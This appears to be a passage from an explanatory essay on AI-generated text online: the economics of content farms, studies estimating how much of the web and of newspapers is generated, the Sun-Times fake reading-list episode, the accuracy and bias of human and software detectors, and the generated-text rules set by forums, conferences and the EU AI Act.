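A content farm is a publisher that produces many cheap articles to earn advertising money from visits. In the 2000s, well before ChatGPT, companies such as Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow, paid freelancers to write about whatever people were searching for online. Yahoo bought a similar company, Associated Content, for $90 million in 2010. Some writers earned $3.50 an article, which the publisher could recover with 700 views at an illustrative rate of $5 per thousand. Many writers knew little about their subjects, but a person had at least thought about what each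 article said.

Newspapers bought cheap copy too. In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* stopped using articles from the supplier Journatic after accusations of plagiarism and invented bylines, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025).

Language models removed the limit that writers' pay had set on the number of articles. The largest group of advertising sites that He and Govindan traced to one owner had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single fictitious author. Those posts would have cost about a million dollars at $3.50 each and about $14,500 at 5 cents each.

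Other operators buy news sites that already have a reputation and fill them with generated articles. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that a company called Brown Brothers Media did this, publishing many thousands of generated articles a month. The company claimed more than 50 million page views a month in 2025. If that is true, the sites would have earned more than $250,000 a month at $5 per thousand views.

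Most generated websites are probably not content farms in this sense. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive on 79.6 percent of mostly generated sites, compared with 59.9 percent of others, but many belonged to plumbers, clinics and other businesses looking for customers. Only 16.9 percent used AdSense, Google's advertising service for small publishers.

### How much published text is generated

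About one in eleven American newspaper articles published online in the summer of 2025 was at least partly AI-generated, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). Pangram's detector classified 5.2 percent of the study's 186,507 articles, drawn from 1,528 newspapers, as AI-generated and another 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI text.

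Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but an outside test found that the company's detector wrongly flagged only 0.08 percent of human texts. The detector also flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT appeared. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, false alarms would account for fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 articles it flagged.

The detector flagged AI text in 9.3 percent of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7 percent at larger ones. The pursuit of traffic doesn't explain all of this AI use. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text, and guest contributors such as politicians and executives were mostly responsible.

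Estimates of how much of the whole web is AI-generated depend on whether researchers count new pages or everything online. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured new pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled everything that Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, could reach. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive but included every language and corrected for AI detectors' mistakes.

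| Study | Sample | Detector and errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram; flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT | About 35% of new sites generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025 |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 English-language sites, 15 pages from each | Binoculars; wrongly flags 0.12% of human sites, misses many made with new models | 20.9% of sites first archived in early 2026 mostly generated |
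| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls | Open Pangram; wrongly flags about 1% of pages | 10% of pages in July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 71 crawls | Open Pangram and Binoculars, with errors estimated and corrected | About 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages in August 2026 |

The last two studies disagree sharply about English pages. One possible reason is that Visokay and colleagues allowed for generated pages that the detector misses. The standard correction is

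true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of generated pages caught − false-positive rate).

Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram, a free version of the detector, catches about 72.5 percent of fully generated English text. If the same rate holds for Pew's pages, the corrected share is (10 − 1) ÷ (72.5 − 1), or about 13 percent, which is still far below 33 percent.

The rest of the gap may come from what each study counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. They also set the detector to flag pages more readily and relied on their statistical model to remove the errors. At that setting, the detector wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022. The Pew Research Center checked its results with Pangram's more accurate commercial detector and got similar totals. It seems safe to say that at least about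 a tenth of English pages contain a significant amount of AI text, but the estimate of a third is much less certain.

Pew found signs of AI authorship in 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, which is close to the figure from Dolezal and colleagues. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, though, and dated pages may not be typical.

He and Govindan found a peak of 25 percent among sites from the first half of 2025, followed by a fall. Their figure is probably too low, because their detector works poorly on newer models. It missed all the test sites they made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

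Readers probably see generated text less often than these averages suggest. According to Visokay and colleagues, nearly four fifths of the growth since late 2021 came from sites that few important sites link to, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. On the most widely linked sites, the share was 11.6 percent.

Marketing firms have published higher estimates. Graphite, which helps companies rank in search results, estimated that 49.9 percent of new English articles in early 2026 were mainly generated by AI, according to Search Engine Journal. Such estimates are a reason to investigate, but they shouldn't outweigh studies that publish their sampling methods and error rates.

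### Ten books that did not exist

The *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a machine-written summer reading list on May 18, 2025, in a 64-page section called "Heat Index". The first ten of the 15 books listed did not exist. According to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025), the list began with *Tidewater Dreams*, a novel attributed to Isabel Allende, and the first real book was Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* carried the same section.

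Marco Buscaglia, a Chicago freelancer who wrote most of the section, had used AI to produce the list. He told 404 Media, for its article *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List*, that he normally checked such material but had not done so this time, and said he was "completely embarrassed".

King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made material to newspapers, supplied the section. The company said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*. Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the *Sun-Times*, told 404 Media that it did not review such inserts, mainly because they came from another newspaper publisher, as Willison notes. Evidently nobody at either company looked up the books, which would have taken perhaps fifteen minutes.

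The paper was short of money. Two months earlier, it had announced that a fifth of its staff had accepted buyouts (Connecticut Public, 2025). A licensed section let it offer readers 64 extra pages without assigning its own reporters to them.

Readers discovered the problem. A book podcaster posted the page on Instagram and the novelist Rachael King shared it on Bluesky, according to Futurism. The paper first replied that the section was "not editorial content" and that its newsroom had not created or approved it. This drew mockery because the cover had the newspaper's name on it and didn't indicate that anyone else had made the section. A statement on behalf of newsroom staff said they were "horrified by this slop syndication".

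The paper then apologised. Melissa Bell, the owner's chief executive, said it was "equally unacceptable" not to have told readers that the section came from outside the newsroom, as quoted in Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. The paper did not charge subscribers for that edition and promised to prevent anything similar from happening again. King Features fired Buscaglia, according to Fortune (2025). Neither the refund nor the freelancer's firing made anyone responsible for checking future inserts.

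Still, the *Sun-Times* had subscribers to refund and a reputation to protect. If one of the egg sites had published the same list, it would have kept the advertising money without having to apologise to anyone.

### What search engines do about it

Most content farms depend on search engines for visitors, so a search engine can ruin one by hiding its pages. Google tried this in 2011 with an update called Panda, which lowered the ranking of low-quality sites. In March 2024 it added a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. The rule applies whether people or machines write the pages. A companion rule covers buying expired web addresses to exploit the reputation of their previous owners.

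A rule based on purpose is sensible because it allows a generated article that an engineer has carefully checked, but still covers a farm that pays people to write rubbish. It is hard to enforce, though, because Google has to infer the purpose from the pages. Google said in 2024 that, by its own evaluations, this and earlier efforts had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 percent.

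Brown Brothers Media shows that large operators could still get past Google's rule in 2026. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, found its articles at the top of Google News' personalised page. Most of its traffic seemed to come from Google. When they contacted Google, it gave them only a generic comment and took no lasting action that they could see. Google appeared to act only after they published the investigation, and Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing by the end of September. One case can't show how well the rule works overall, because journalists are unlikely to investigate content farms that Google has already hidden.

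The evidence about Microsoft's search engine, Bing, is better. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on it. For 63.5 percent of them, at least one of the top 20 results led to a mostly AI-generated site. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others, so Bing was hardly penalising them. Google may treat such sites differently.

### When the search engine answers the question

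Search engines increasingly put a generated answer above the list of links. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg can read the answer and leave, and the page that supplied it earns nothing. In February 2026, 60 percent of US adults said they read such summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*.

The summaries seem to reduce clicks. Pew tracked 900 Americans' browsing in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary link on 8 percent of visits to Google result pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The true effect could be smaller, because Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, where people would have clicked fewer links anyway.

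Fewer visits make every article less profitable, but they hurt expensive articles most. If visits halve, each $50 article in the earlier example gets 7,500 views instead of 15,000 and loses $12.50. Each 5-cent article gets 25 views instead of 50 and still makes a profit of 7.5 cents. The publisher of 20,000 generated articles now makes $1,500 instead of $4,000 and would need more than 53,000 articles to make as much as before. Adding articles works only if they attract new visitors, since people search for a limited number of topics about eggs.

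DoubleVerify's counts fit this pattern. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that the company found more than five times as many slop sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and that their total traffic quadrupled. Average traffic per site therefore fell by at least a fifth. But DoubleVerify sells tools for detecting such sites, and it may have become better at finding small ones.

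AI answers also give companies a new reason to publish, because a page can make chatbots more likely to recommend their products even if no person opens it. A company that makes $500 on each mattress earns as much from one extra sale as from 100,000 page views at $5 per thousand. It could post hundreds of generated comparisons that favour its mattress, in the hope that a chatbot repeats one. Flynn and Fischer write that this competition has made the incentive problems of search worse.

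AI answers therefore probably weaken the incentive to publish articles for advertising revenue, but strengthen it for anyone with something to sell. Generated text has continued to grow. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share of web pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

### Reports that nobody would pay a reporter to write

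The low cost of generated articles makes content farms profitable, and it also gives publishers their best defence for using them. A report on a school football match in a small town might interest 100 people and earn 50 cents. No newspaper can afford to send a reporter for that, but it can publish a report generated from the official score for 5 cents. The town's readers are better off with this report because they would otherwise have none.

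Weather reports are the clearest case, because readers want the right temperature and don't need anyone's experience of the rain. Russell and colleagues found more AI use in weather articles than in those on any other topic, and they accept that automated reports built from templates can improve newspapers. Advance Publications used AI in 81 percent of its weather articles and disclosed that it uses AI for weather reports. As with the railway announcement, the company decides in advance what to tell people for each measurement.

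AI may also bring local news to people who read other languages. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 31 percent of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, compared with 8 percent of English articles. They suggest bilingual newspapers rely on machine translation. If a person did the original reporting, a translated article still conveys that person's testimony to readers who would otherwise have missed it.

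The defence is weaker when a model writes freely. A template can only insert the day's rainfall into a fixed sentence, whereas a language model may add that this was the wettest May in a decade. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that the detector had classified as generated and 100 classified as human. They found invented or incorrect claims in 41 of the generated articles and 5 of the human ones. Some of this difference may be due to editing, since the newspapers that use AI most tend to be small and may have fewer editors to catch mistakes.

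By contrast, Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text in each month's new web pages and the rate of false statements. But they compared monthly averages over less than three years, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The newspaper check is better evidence about individual articles, and it suggests that publishers who save money on writing need to spend some of the savings on checking.

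Many publishers also use AI for much more than routine data. The detector flagged 67.7 percent of Boone Newsmedia's science and technology articles, and Russell and colleagues found AI-generated replies in a popular advice column. A shortage of reporters doesn't justify these replies, because a reader who wanted a chatbot's advice could have asked one.

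## How readers spot generated text, and the rules communities have made

Newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI, so readers who want to avoid generated text usually have to recognise it from the prose. Many look for signs such as frequent dashes, the word "moreover" or a vaguely hopeful last paragraph. Models produce these more often than people do, but they learned them from human writing. A reader who relies on these signs will therefore sometimes wrongly accuse a writer of using AI.

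### A million abstracts and one abstract

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models have changed scientists' vocabulary. They collected 15.1 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they used its frequency in 2021 and 2022 to project its frequency in 2024, then compared the projection with the actual frequency. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

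That excess suggests that at least 5.2 percent of the abstracts were written or edited with a language model. To catch more of them, the researchers counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a group of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a separate group of ten common words, so the researchers concluded that at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts were written or edited with a model.

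The true share was probably much higher, because many abstracts that go through a model contain none of these words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, allow for some of the misses. If *q* is the share of abstracts that contain a word, and *h* is the share that would contain it if nobody used a model, the share that went through a model is at least

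(*q* − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*).

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, against an expected 33 percent, which implies that a model helped write at least 25 percent of them. Counting larger groups of words gives an estimate of 31 percent for abstracts from 2024. By December 2025, 89 percent of full papers showed signs of a model's help, though in some of them the model may have polished only a paragraph.

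The same figures show why one word can't prove that a model was used on a particular text. Of every 100 abstracts from that December, 50 contain "these", but 33 would have contained it anyway, and there is no way to tell from the word which are the other 17. "Delves" is much better evidence, since only about one in 28 of the 2024 abstracts that contain it would have done so without models. But few abstracts contain it, and anyone who treated it as proof would still be wrong about roughly 4 percent of the people they accused. They would be wrong more often if scientists have picked up the word from reading generated text, which Kobak and colleagues can't rule out. Some writers now avoid the best-known words on purpose.

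Readers disagree about the signs of generated text. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared survey answers from students in Vermont with 11,882 warnings that editors had placed on Wikipedia pages they thought contained generated text. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional prose, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotion. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often react to a mismatch between a text and its setting, such as praise in an encyclopaedia or flat neutrality in a message from a friend. This explains the contradiction well, but it also means that a person who writes in an unusual way may sound like a machine. The researchers didn't check how many of the flagged pages were generated. Three editors placed about 70 percent of the warnings, so the Wikipedia evidence largely reflects what a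 few people have learned to notice.

### How well people and software do

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to tell generated text from human writing. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that 1,054 participants couldn't reliably distinguish news articles by six models from human ones. Each participant made only about two judgements, too few to show whether some were unusually good at it. Teaching experience doesn't help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, describes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of generated academic texts and 64 percent of human ones.

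People who often use models for writing are much better at spotting generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five such people judge 300 non-fiction articles, half of them generated. Their majority vote was wrong about one article, which was generated. Individually, they mistook between 1.3 and 12 percent of the human articles for generated ones. In an easier test, four people with little experience of AI writing made that mistake with about half of the human articles, and they were almost as confident as the five.

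The experienced readers looked for overused words, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", formulaic structure, and a lack of original ideas. Inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. But experience with one model doesn't always help with the next. One of the five experienced readers caught at least 87 percent of articles by earlier models but only 17 percent of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro, partly because this reader took informality as a sign of a human writer. The models in the test date from 2024, so experienced readers may do worse against today's models.

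Detection software has become much more accurate since 2023, when OpenAI withdrew its own detector because of its low accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of detectors on 9,687 English texts known to be written by people. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them as AI-generated. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a prompt asking who wrote the text, flagged one. Each caught 97 percent of fully generated texts. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but a separate study, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), also found that false positives were rare. An earlier version of Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT.

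The same test shows how much generated text a good detector can miss. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models reduce abstracts to their key points and then rewrite the abstracts from those points. Pangram classified 6.5 percent of GPT-5's versions as fully human, but 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. Pangram's positive results therefore deserve much more trust than its negative ones, at least for text that a model has rewritten.

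Readers who object that nobody is behind an article may care more about who came up with its ideas than who worded it. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could identify who had supplied a document's claims, events and organisation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 97 percent of the time on average across a sample of 860 documents. Where a model had only written or polished the prose, it correctly credited a person with the ideas in 99 percent of cases. Software may soon be able to tell the engineer's article from the developer's. But the test documents fell into neat categories, unlike most real collaborations. Such software also couldn't show whether anybody had checked a claim or ever lost a database.

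### What a 1 percent error rate does

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 articles, all written by people, and runs them through a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human writing. The forum would falsely accuse about 10 writers of using AI.

If 50 generated articles also arrive and the detector catches 90 percent of them, it flags 45 generated articles and the same 10 human ones, so 18 percent of the flagged articles are human-written. If 1,000 generated articles arrive instead, it flags 900 of them, and only about 1 percent of the flagged articles are human-written. A moderator therefore can't judge how likely a flagged article is to be generated from the detector's error rate alone, because the likelihood also depends on how much generated text the forum receives.

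The next table applies the error rates from these tests to 1,000 honest articles.

| Who or what judges | Human texts wrongly flagged | Honest articles accused per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers with little experience of AI writing (Russell and colleagues) | About 50% | About 500 |
| Experienced readers, judging alone (Russell and colleagues) | 1.3% to 12% | 13 to 120 |
| Pangram 3.3.2 (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 0.02% | 0.2 |
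| Pangram 4.1 (Desai and colleagues) | None of 9,687 | 0, though up to about 0.3 fits the data |

Each test used different texts, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the different texts can't explain such a large gap between people and the best software.

Using several detectors can increase the chance of wrongly flagging human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors that each wrongly flagged about 1 percent of human abstracts. When they treated a flag from any one detector as enough, the share rose to 11.9 percent. A reader who pastes an article into one detector after another until one flags it is doing much the same.

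Small risks also add up for people who write a lot. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written articles, someone who publishes 50 a year has a 39 percent chance of at least one false accusation, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags someone's style once is likely to do it again. The accusations would then fall repeatedly on some writers and never on others.

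### Who pays for suspicion

In May 2026, people accused a writer of using AI for a story competing for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The writer was later cleared of misconduct, and the story won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months too early, since the latest models can answer the question well. In 2023, a professor in Texas threatened to fail a whole class after asking ChatGPT whether it had written their work. ChatGPT couldn't tell, and the university cleared every student except one, who had admitted using it.

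Accusations may be common in schools, where many teachers use AI detectors. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. In June 2024, Gizmodo reported that some freelance writers had lost work because detectors had misclassified their articles as AI-generated. Accused writers can rarely prove their innocence from the finished text, and may have to produce old drafts or a document's editing history.

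The accusation can also be an insult, as in the Amazon reviews. When Morgenstern and colleagues showed students a conversation in which someone objects that "this feels very chatgpt", some took the remark as criticism of the other person's attitude. An accusation meant this way can be hard to refute because it isn't about who wrote the text.

The risk is greatest for people who write in a second language. Many detectors measure how predictable each word is, because models tend to choose likely words, but learners with a small vocabulary do too. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of essays by non-native writers of English. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a more recent test of sixteen detectors that still flagged learners' essays more often than other essays.

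The size of the problem depends heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that second-language authors had written before ChatGPT. Individual detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from almost none of the manuscripts to all of them. After professional editors improved the English, one detector's error rate fell from 16.7 to 7.6 percent, while another's rose from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. None of the 13 was a commercial detector like Pangram, so we can infer little from these results about forums that use one. The direction of the bias also varies by language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that learners' essays in Czech were less predictable on average than native speakers' essays.

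More accurate detectors don't help second-language writers who use AI for fluency. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, 72 percent of biomedical papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers showed signs of AI help in 2025, compared with 37 percent from English-speaking countries. If a researcher in Seoul drafts a paper in rough English and has a model rewrite it, a detector may correctly flag the result, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that nobody thought about the paper.

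NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its 2026 position paper submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4 percent, without review. If Pangram is as accurate on papers as on abstracts, probably none of the 178 was written entirely by humans, though some authors may still have meant everything their papers said.

### Rules about who worded the text

A community can make rules about how a text was produced, or it can require someone to be answerable for the text, meaning able and obliged to defend what it asserts. The table shows how six rules would apply to the engineer's article and the developer's, assuming each took the form that the rule covers.

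| Rule | The engineer's checked article | The developer's skimmed article |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News, for comments | Banned | Banned |
| Wikipedia, for encyclopaedia articles | Banned | Banned |
| LessWrong, for posts | Allowed in a labelled block | Allowed in a labelled block |
| EA Forum, for posts | Allowed with an automatic label | Allowed with an automatic label |
| STOC 2027, for research papers | Allowed with a video explaining it | Allowed only if the developer can explain it in a video |
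| EU AI Act, for text on matters of public interest | No label needed if someone holds editorial responsibility | Label needed, unless skimming counts as review |

The rules about provenance treat the two articles alike, although only one author could defend what their article says. This is a serious fault in a rule meant to protect readers from unexamined claims, but less serious in a rule meant to protect conversation.

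Hacker News, the programmers' forum, banned generated and AI-edited comments in March 2026. People in a conversation want a reply from the person they are addressing, and a comment from ChatGPT doesn't give them that, even if it is correct and well written. The ban is hard on people who find writing difficult. In the discussion that followed, one user described their unaided thoughts as "weird and generally intractable" and said a model made them readable. Others replied that they would still rather read the original, and one far preferred rough thoughts about amateur boat building to another generated comment. Another user complained that people on the site were constantly accusing humans of being bots.

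The ban covers comments, not the articles that users link to. The moderator has described a stigma against generated writing in those articles. A stigma lets readers use their own judgement without a rule, but a wrongly accused author has nobody to appeal to.

Wikipedia's reasons are different, because readers don't take an encyclopaedia article as one person's testimony. Its articles are supposed to rest on published sources, and models often invent sources or cite ones that don't support the text. One volunteer who reviews new articles said in 2025 that reviewers were "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". In August of that year, editors adopted a speedy deletion policy that lets suspected generated articles be removed without the usual week of discussion. Typical signs include leftover chatbot replies such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", which are much stronger evidence than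 any feature of the writing style.

In March 2026, the English Wikipedia went further and banned editors from using models to generate or rewrite article text, except to copy-edit their own writing or translate articles from other editions of Wikipedia. The exceptions are sensible because someone has already written the content in both cases, and many second-language editors can still use models for these tasks. The ban also saves volunteers from checking large numbers of plausible footnotes that models can produce quickly. But it doesn't address bad articles that people write themselves, and it excludes good generated articles that an expert has checked.

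LessWrong's moderators want posts to be testimony, for the reasons given earlier, so they require authors to separate a model's words from their own. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* defines "LLM output" as any of the following:

- text that a model wrote entirely
- text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised
- text that a model wrote and a person then revised

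All of this has to go into blocks that name the model. Computer code is exempt, and so is light editing by a model. One moderator explained that correcting scattered sentences is light editing, while rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs is not. The policy's footnote on the word "substantially" reads only, "We’ll know it when we see it." An author may also use facts, arguments and examples that a model found, as long as they don't copy its wording.

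A detector now automatically rejects posts, even by established members, if the text outside these blocks scores above a threshold. The previous guideline called for at least one minute of work per 50 words (18 minutes for the developer's article), but also for writing that didn't sound like an AI assistant. In practice, this amounted to a ban that moderators enforced unevenly.

The definition only partly serves the moderators' purpose. The engineer's article has to go in a block however thoroughly the engineer has revised it, while someone who takes every argument from Claude without understanding it and rewords it all doesn't need a label. One member also objected that scrupulous authors will give up a useful tool while others use it secretly, although the detector should limit this. The best argument for the rule is that it shows readers exactly which sentences to treat as the author's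 own.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, labels whole posts instead. At first, it required authors to disclose AI writing. According to the policy the EA Forum (2026) adopted on July 3, this failed because careful authors added unnecessary notices about research help or copy-editing, while people who had posted low-effort generated text claimed to have edited it heavily and to endorse it. The forum now runs each post through Pangram and gives it either no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "\~Entirely AI Written". Authors can see the label before they publish and can dispute it with the moderators.

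Automatic labels are an improvement because they don't depend on authors' honesty, but their middle categories are less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, rarely labelled old human essays "AI", but made many more mistakes when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use. The forum has set its thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label, which should reduce false accusations.

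Readers also can't tell from a percentage which parts to trust. When a LessWrong member proposed such a scale, a moderator replied that calling a post half AI-written hardly helps. If the post includes "I was surprised by X", readers still don't know whether anyone was surprised. In the experiments described earlier, readers marked down a story as much for an AI collaborator as for an AI author, so a "partly AI" label may hurt a careful writer nearly as much as a "fully AI" label.

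Two members of the EA Forum disagreed about whether wording is the right thing to label. One argued that an author who repeats a model's bad research in their own words does more harm than one who checks the research and lets the model write. The other accepted that this could happen but said that votes could deal with bad arguments, and wanted to know whether they were talking to a person, which nobody can judge from the quality of the ideas. Both concerns are reasonable, but no single label could address them both.

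### Rules about who answers for the text

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI as much as they like but requires them to show that they understand the result. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference needs a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

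The video restores some of the difference in effort that cover letters have lost, since authors who don't understand a proof must learn it before they can explain it, which is the purpose of the requirement. It is also fairer to second-language authors than a test of their prose, though some may find English harder to speak than to write. Its main weakness is that an author could read out a script that a model wrote, and only live questions would expose them.

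Reviewers also have to find time for the videos. By November 2026, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received, or more. The limit of five papers per author evidently wasn't enough to keep submissions down. The rules also don't address the complaint that generated prose is tiresome to read.

The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI generated or altered it. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Act's timetable, this duty has applied since August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed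 giving the makers of existing AI systems more time to meet a separate duty to mark their output in a form that software can read, but it didn't propose delaying the disclosure duty.

The exemption makes sense if readers need somebody to hold to account. A newspaper that checks a generated report on a council meeting, prints it and corrects any mistakes is treating readers much as it always has. The exemption doesn't help readers who object to concealment, since the newspaper needn't tell them that a model wrote the report. Most of the newspapers' AI use described earlier could fall under a similar exemption if editors had read the articles before publication.

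If a quick skim counts as review, a publisher can avoid the label without knowing what its articles claim. If review means checking the facts, reviewing a typical generated article would cost a content farm far more than the article earns. A farm that obeyed the law would then have to label its articles or lose money on them, though one that hides its owner may skip both the label and the review.
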